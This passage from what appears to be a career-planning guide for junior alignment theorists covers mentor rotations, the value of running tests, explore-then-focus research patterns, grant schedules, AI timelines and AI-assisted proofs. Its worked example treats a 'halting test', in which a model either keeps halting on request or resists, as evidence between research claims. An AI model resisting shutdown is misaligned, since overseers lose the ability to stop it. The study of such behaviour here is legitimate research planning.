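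The next factor is access to mentors. A theorist who can find mentors in only one lineage can still work in it, with someone from another lineage reading the work at each checkpoint. Someone with no mentor could look for a shared problem, because asking three people whether they would use a result takes a few hours of their time. They could also work on a claim that its proponents have published in precise form, such as ARC's no-coincidence conjecture.

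A quick lineage test is worth doing before a long commitment if the result could change the theorist's choice. If both sides would interpret every result differently, the theorist should skip the test and could use the time for a rotation.

Credences matter most when the other three conditions leave more than one option open. If the theorist thinks A and B are about equally likely, the shared problem is a strong choice. If one claim seems much more likely, the theorist should usually bet on it. A theorist with even credences can explore first if they have two years of funding, willing mentors and a good test. If they have only a year and no test, the shared problem is the better choice.

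These conditions can conflict. A theorist might strongly favour one claim about the hard part and also have an offer from an excellent mentor in another research tradition. The offer could still be worth taking if the mentor would teach a skill needed for pursuing that claim, but the theorist would then be accepting it for the training and shouldn't count those months as a test of the claim.

### How much time a test is worth

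A test helps a theorist choose between projects only if some result would make them choose differently. The value of the information from the test is the expected value of the best choice after seeing the result, minus the expected value of the best choice without it.

Take the halting test from the section on lineage tests and the illustrative payoff scores for the three research problems. On the theorist's own numbers, the model keeps halting on request with probability 0.2 if A is right and 0.6 if A is wrong. The test therefore has a 0.44 chance of going against A and a 0.56 chance of supporting it. The scores then become:

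| | Chance | Specific to A | Specific to B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | 4.45 | 4.05 | **4.75** |
| Model resists (supports A) | 0.56 | **5.75** | 3.18 | 4.82 |
| Model keeps halting (against A) | 0.44 | 2.80 | **5.16** | 4.66 |

Without the test, the theorist takes the shared problem for 4.75. With it, they take the A-specific problem after a favourable result and the B-specific problem after an unfavourable one. The average is

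0.56 × 5.75 + 0.44 × 5.16 ≈ 5.49.

The test also takes time. If usefulness is proportional to the time left, a test that takes t months is worth doing as long as 5.49 × (24 − t) / 24 is more than 4.75, so t must be less than about 3.2. A three-month test would therefore gain the theorist almost nothing. A one-month test would leave an expected value of about 5.26.

The test is worth much less under the lineage's numbers. If the model would keep halting with probability 0.5 under A and 0.6 otherwise, the expected value with the test is only 4.79, which makes the test worth about six days. A theorist who isn't sure which numbers are right could weight them equally, which makes the probability under A 0.35 and the test worth about 1.3 months. Spending an afternoon getting the lineage to agree on a number may therefore help the decision more than improving the experiment for a month.

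Even a perfect test of A would raise the expected value only to 7.25, because it couldn't distinguish B from C. The theorist should spend at most 8.3 months on the test.

The answer also depends on the scores. If the shared problem were worth one point more under every claim, it would stay ahead after either result, so the test wouldn't affect the choice. The same happens when credences are lopsided. With 0.70 on A and 0.15 on each of the others, the A-specific problem stays ahead by 4.78 to 4.72 even if the model keeps halting. A theorist who is that confident may still want to run the test, since a published result could affect many other people's choices.

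### Exploring first and then focusing

The calculation favours a short period of exploration followed by commitment. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) found a similar sequence around the start of hot streaks, which are runs of high-impact work close together in a career. Its data included 20,040 scientists, and it measured the impact of their papers by the citations each received within ten years.

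They sorted each scientist's papers into topics according to shared references, the method used in the earlier study of physicists who switch topics. Then they measured how widely the papers were spread. If a share pᵢ of n papers is on topic i, the measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n.

H is 0 when all the papers are on the same topic and 1 when each is on a different one. A scientist counted as exploring when H was above their own average and as focusing when it was below.

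As a baseline, Liu and his co-authors gave each career a hot streak with a random starting date. In the real careers, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely than in the baseline to start when a scientist moved from exploring to focusing. This is a relative increase, so a 10% chance would become about 12%. Hot streaks were less likely than in the baseline to start when a scientist explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first. Artists and film directors showed the same pattern.

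These are correlations, because nobody told the scientists when to explore or focus. A scientist may settle on a topic because it is already going well, in which case the good idea causes the focus. A promising result may also attract funding and collaborators, and Liu and colleagues did find that teams grew during hot streaks. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for career stage and other individual characteristics, but they acknowledge that early feedback such as peer review may have influenced what people focused on. People who explored for years and then left science are probably rare in the data.

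The study is also a poor guide to how long a junior theorist should explore. It measured scientists' topics over two-year windows, so six months of rotations would fill only a quarter of a window. Scientists whose hot streak came at the very start of their careers had no earlier papers to show whether they had explored.

A smaller result is that scientists were less likely to go on to focus on the most recent, most cited or most popular topic they had explored. That fits the advice to wait, after finishing a rotation, before adopting the last mentor's view.

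### A schedule for 24 months

This schedule combines two rotations, a test, and a bet. It has no rotation for C, which has the lowest credence, but C can still affect the choice through the shared problem.

| Months | Work | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five-entry forms, prediction exercise, list of shared problems; ask both sides to predict the test result | Is there a test whose result both sides would accept? |
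| 2–5 | Two months with a mentor for A, then two with a mentor for B | Have the credences moved, and would the test still change the choice? |
| 6 | Lineage test, with a limit of four weeks | Choose the problem specific to A, the one specific to B, or the shared one |
| 7–11 | Tracked bet on that problem | First checkpoint: continue, or compare with the best alternative |
| 12–15 | Same bet, if it survives | Second checkpoint: stop if both milestones were missed |
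| 16–22 | Finish the bet, or work on a smaller second project | Is there a result that someone else can use? |
| 23–24 | Write up, hand over notes and apply for the next position | |

The test has a four-week limit because, with the averaged probabilities, it is worth about one of the 19 months the theorist has left at the start of month 6. If the two sides haven't agreed on predictions by the end of month 5, the theorist should skip the test and start the bet a month early.

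Milestones have to be smaller here than in a bet that lasts the full two years, because the first checkpoint comes after five months. A theorist might promise a worked example instead of a theorem.

A favourable test also makes it reasonable to be more patient with A later. Suppose the test raises credence in A to 0.57 and the theorist then misses the first milestone. Credence in the approach falls to 0.33, as before, so the chance that A is the hard part and the approach is sound is about 0.19. The corresponding chance for starting on B, whose credence is now 0.25, is only about 0.13. In the earlier example without a test, one missed milestone made B look better.

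After a second miss, A falls to about 0.11. B is slightly ahead, but with seven months left, the theorist could lose most of that advantage while learning the new subject. They should write up the failure before deciding, and could use the remaining time to work on a small shared problem instead of switching.

### A schedule for six months

A scaled-down version of the plan wouldn't work for a theorist with only six months. Rotations would take up too much of the grant, and the halting test is worth only about ten days if the theorist averages the two sets of probabilities.

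- Weeks 1 and 2: fill in the forms, ask each lineage about one or two candidate problems, and find someone willing to read a draft.
- Weeks 3 and 4: run a test only if it takes less than ten days and both sides have already made predictions. Otherwise start the project now.
- Weeks 5 to 12: work on one narrow problem. At the end of week 12, decide whether to continue with it or reduce it to a part that can be finished. Apply for further funding now.
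- Weeks 13 to 20: finish the result, or find a clear counterexample that explains why it can't be true.
- Weeks 21 to 26: write it up, answer the reader's objections and prepare to continue elsewhere.

The project should leave something useful even if the theorist never works in alignment again. A proof of a special case or a corrected definition with three examples is a good choice. A new theory of agency would be a bad choice, because an unfinished one is hard for anyone else to use.

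Funding applications belong in the middle of the schedule because programmes such as MATS close applications months before they start. The theorist will therefore apply before finishing the result, so the notes from week 12 should be clear enough to send to a referee.

### Why two-week sprints are too short

Neel Nanda, who supervises beginners in interpretability, gave very different advice in 2025. He suggested learning the basics in at most a month, then spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, he recommended working in sprints of one or two weeks, reviewing each one when it ends, and switching to another project unless the current one is going very well.

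This makes sense when an experiment takes minutes. Nanda separates research skills by how soon a researcher gets feedback on them. Someone can find out within hours whether an experiment ran properly, but needs weeks to learn when to change direction and months to learn to come up with good ideas. A theorist depends heavily on the slow skills from the beginning. If a definition hasn't led to a theorem after two weeks, it may be a bad one or it may need another month.

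Suppose, for illustration, that a sound theoretical approach shows clear progress in 10% of two-week sprints and an unsound one in 5%. One sprint without clear progress would lower a theorist's credence in an approach only from 0.5 to 0.49. A theorist who dropped every approach after one such sprint would abandon 90% of the sound ones. A milestone several months away can distinguish sound approaches from unsound ones much better.

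Sprints are still useful inside a tracked bet. A theorist can spend a week looking for a counterexample or working out the smallest case, then write down what they learned. Nanda also suggests seriously considering a change of direction after two days without learning anything. This rule works well for a proof attempt, as long as the theorist changes the method of proof and not the whole bet.

### If there is less time than the grant suggests

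AI forecasts affect how long a junior theorist can expect to benefit from what they learn by exploring. In 2026 the AI Futures group's median dates were June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. A 24-month grant that began in October 2026 would end between those dates. Other forecasters expect AI systems that can do most human work to take decades. The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things, since a system could automate AI research before it could do every other job. But people also disagree about how fast AI will progress, and a junior theorist is unlikely to settle that.

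The formula for rotations shows how much the disagreement matters. If AI will make the theorist's work obsolete in a year, rotations have to raise the theorist's chance of choosing correctly from 40% to 61%. If the theorist will have five useful years, and the funding to continue, raising it to 43% is enough. A theorist who thinks these two cases are equally likely needs about 45%, because most of the expected working weeks are in the five-year case.

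That average treats every week as equally valuable. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on alignment, so each week might count for more. If weeks in the short future are five times as valuable, the requirement rises to about 50%. These assumptions are illustrative, but they suggest that a theorist who is uncertain about timelines should explore about as much as one planning for two years. Someone confident of a short timeline should explore much less.

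Short timelines also affect which bet to make. Work that needs ten more years, however promising, is worth little to someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in two, unless an AI could continue the work. Precise definitions and careful notes about failed attempts would make it easier to continue. Christiano has accepted a risk of this kind at ARC, which he doesn't expect to reach its most ambitious goals in time.

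Some people would go further and leave theory. The person who started the discussion *AI for agent foundations etc* had the impression that many people think theoretical work is too slow for short timelines and that warning the public matters more. This person broadly agreed, but still wanted someone to try theoretical alignment work with AI's help.

### Theorists who use AI to prove things

A theorist who appears to be Wentworth replied in March 2026 that he and his colleague David used language models at least once a day, mostly to find facts that someone already knew. He said the models often wrote useful code and occasionally completed a technical proof by combining a few such facts, but were still almost always useless for anything novel.

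Other theorists have reported much more help with proofs. Kearns and Roth (2026), who study the theory of machine learning, wrote in May in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools can turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. In one paper, AI filled in details of proofs whose outline they already knew, but they say it contributed key ideas in more recent papers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who started by playing with the models and found that the models could help with new research as well as puzzles.

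A good example from alignment theory is *Failure of the coding theorem for randomized stopping machines* (Mironov, 2026). During a PIBBSS fellowship in summer 2026, Mironov studied a measure of how complicated it is to specify when an event happens. The question came from a proposal for making an idealised agent safer by having it hand control to a mentor before it would do anything drastic that the mentor hasn't done first. Cole Wyeth formulated the problem and GPT-5.6 Sol proved the main theorem. Wyeth sketched one proof for the appendix and GPT-6 Astra supplied the rest. Two models drafted the text, which Mironov edited and rewrote.

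*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), from a MATS extension mentored by Ngo, also acknowledges substantial AI assistance with its mathematics. It is about when a person can rely on their future self to carry out a threat. These two projects show that fellows can use AI in theoretical alignment work, but not how much time it saved, because nobody compared these fellows with similar ones working without it.

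The March report and the summer result are compatible because Wyeth had already turned a safety question into a precise problem, the step Wentworth finds AI worst at. In March, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argued that this step and choosing a direction are now the main bottlenecks in alignment research and are unlikely to go away within 18 months. According to Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026), the mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, similarly say that most modern research consists of working out what the question is.

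AI can generate questions too, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion, a mathematician announced a public collection of problems in AI safety that began as more than 100 pages generated by Claude and GPT. There, Benson-Tilsen doubted that anyone can feasibly direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. Another participant thought many of the problems were ill-defined or too hard. For example, some theorists want to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists, so they have to use philosophical argument to decide which rules should apply before a prover can help.

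### What cheaper proofs change

If AI tutoring reduced onboarding from three weeks to one, a six-week rotation would still leave five weeks for work, and three rotations would take 18 weeks instead of 26. But learning a mentor's reactions would take just as long, and the theorist would have less time to do it, so they should shorten the rotations only if the mentor still meets with them every week.

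Formal tests should also become easier to run, but an AI's failure to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a theorist thinks there is a 50% chance that a conjecture has a counterexample, and a 30% chance that the AI would find one if it existed. A failed search lowers the 50% to about 41%. The 30% is illustrative, and good figures are hard to get. Willison (2026) notes that when OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each, it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

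Making proofs easier to produce also makes some milestones less informative. In the earlier example, meeting a milestone raised credence in the approach from 0.5 to 0.75. If an AI prover gives a sound approach a 0.9 chance of meeting it and an unsound one a 0.7 chance, the same success raises credence only to 0.56. A theorist who uses a prover should choose milestones that depend on the definitions, such as a researcher from another lineage accepting that a formal statement captures a worry they already had.

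Africa expects senior people with good judgement to become more valuable as work such as writing proofs becomes easier. If this is right, a junior theorist may gain more from working with a senior researcher, but seniors may need fewer juniors to carry out their ideas. A theorist arranging a rotation should therefore offer to work on what the mentor finds hard to formulate, as well as on finishing proofs.

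### Signs that the strategy is wrong

A strategy may need changing even when the research is going well. These signs are worth checking every three months:

- The theorist can predict what the next mentor will say about most objections, and why. Another rotation will add little, so they should start the bet early.
- Two lineages want incompatible versions of a shared problem. The theorist should choose one version and treat the project as a bet on that lineage's claim.
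- The theorist has redesigned a test three times and its critics still won't say what would change their minds. They probably have a different standard of evidence, which a short rotation would reveal better than a fourth design.
- Every milestone is on time, but the theorist hasn't discussed the underlying claim with anyone who rejects it since the bet began. A day with the outside reader is a cheap first step, and a lineage test may be worth the time if one objection keeps coming up.
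- An AI system finishes a month of planned work in a day. The theorist should move the next milestone to a part that still needs their judgement, and check whether the remaining problem is still worth a year.
- The theorist is still comparing claims in month 8 of a 24-month grant. They should list the results that would change their choice, and start work if none is likely to arrive within a month.
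- Money will run out before the next checkpoint. The theorist should bring the checkpoint forward and reduce the project to something they can finish.

A theorist can change strategy without changing subject. One who leaves a tracked bet on A to run a test of A keeps most of what they have learned, and can return to the bet if the result supports it. Before switching, they should write down what they expect the new strategy to achieve in its first two months. If they would expect the same from continuing, they may be switching because of a bad week.
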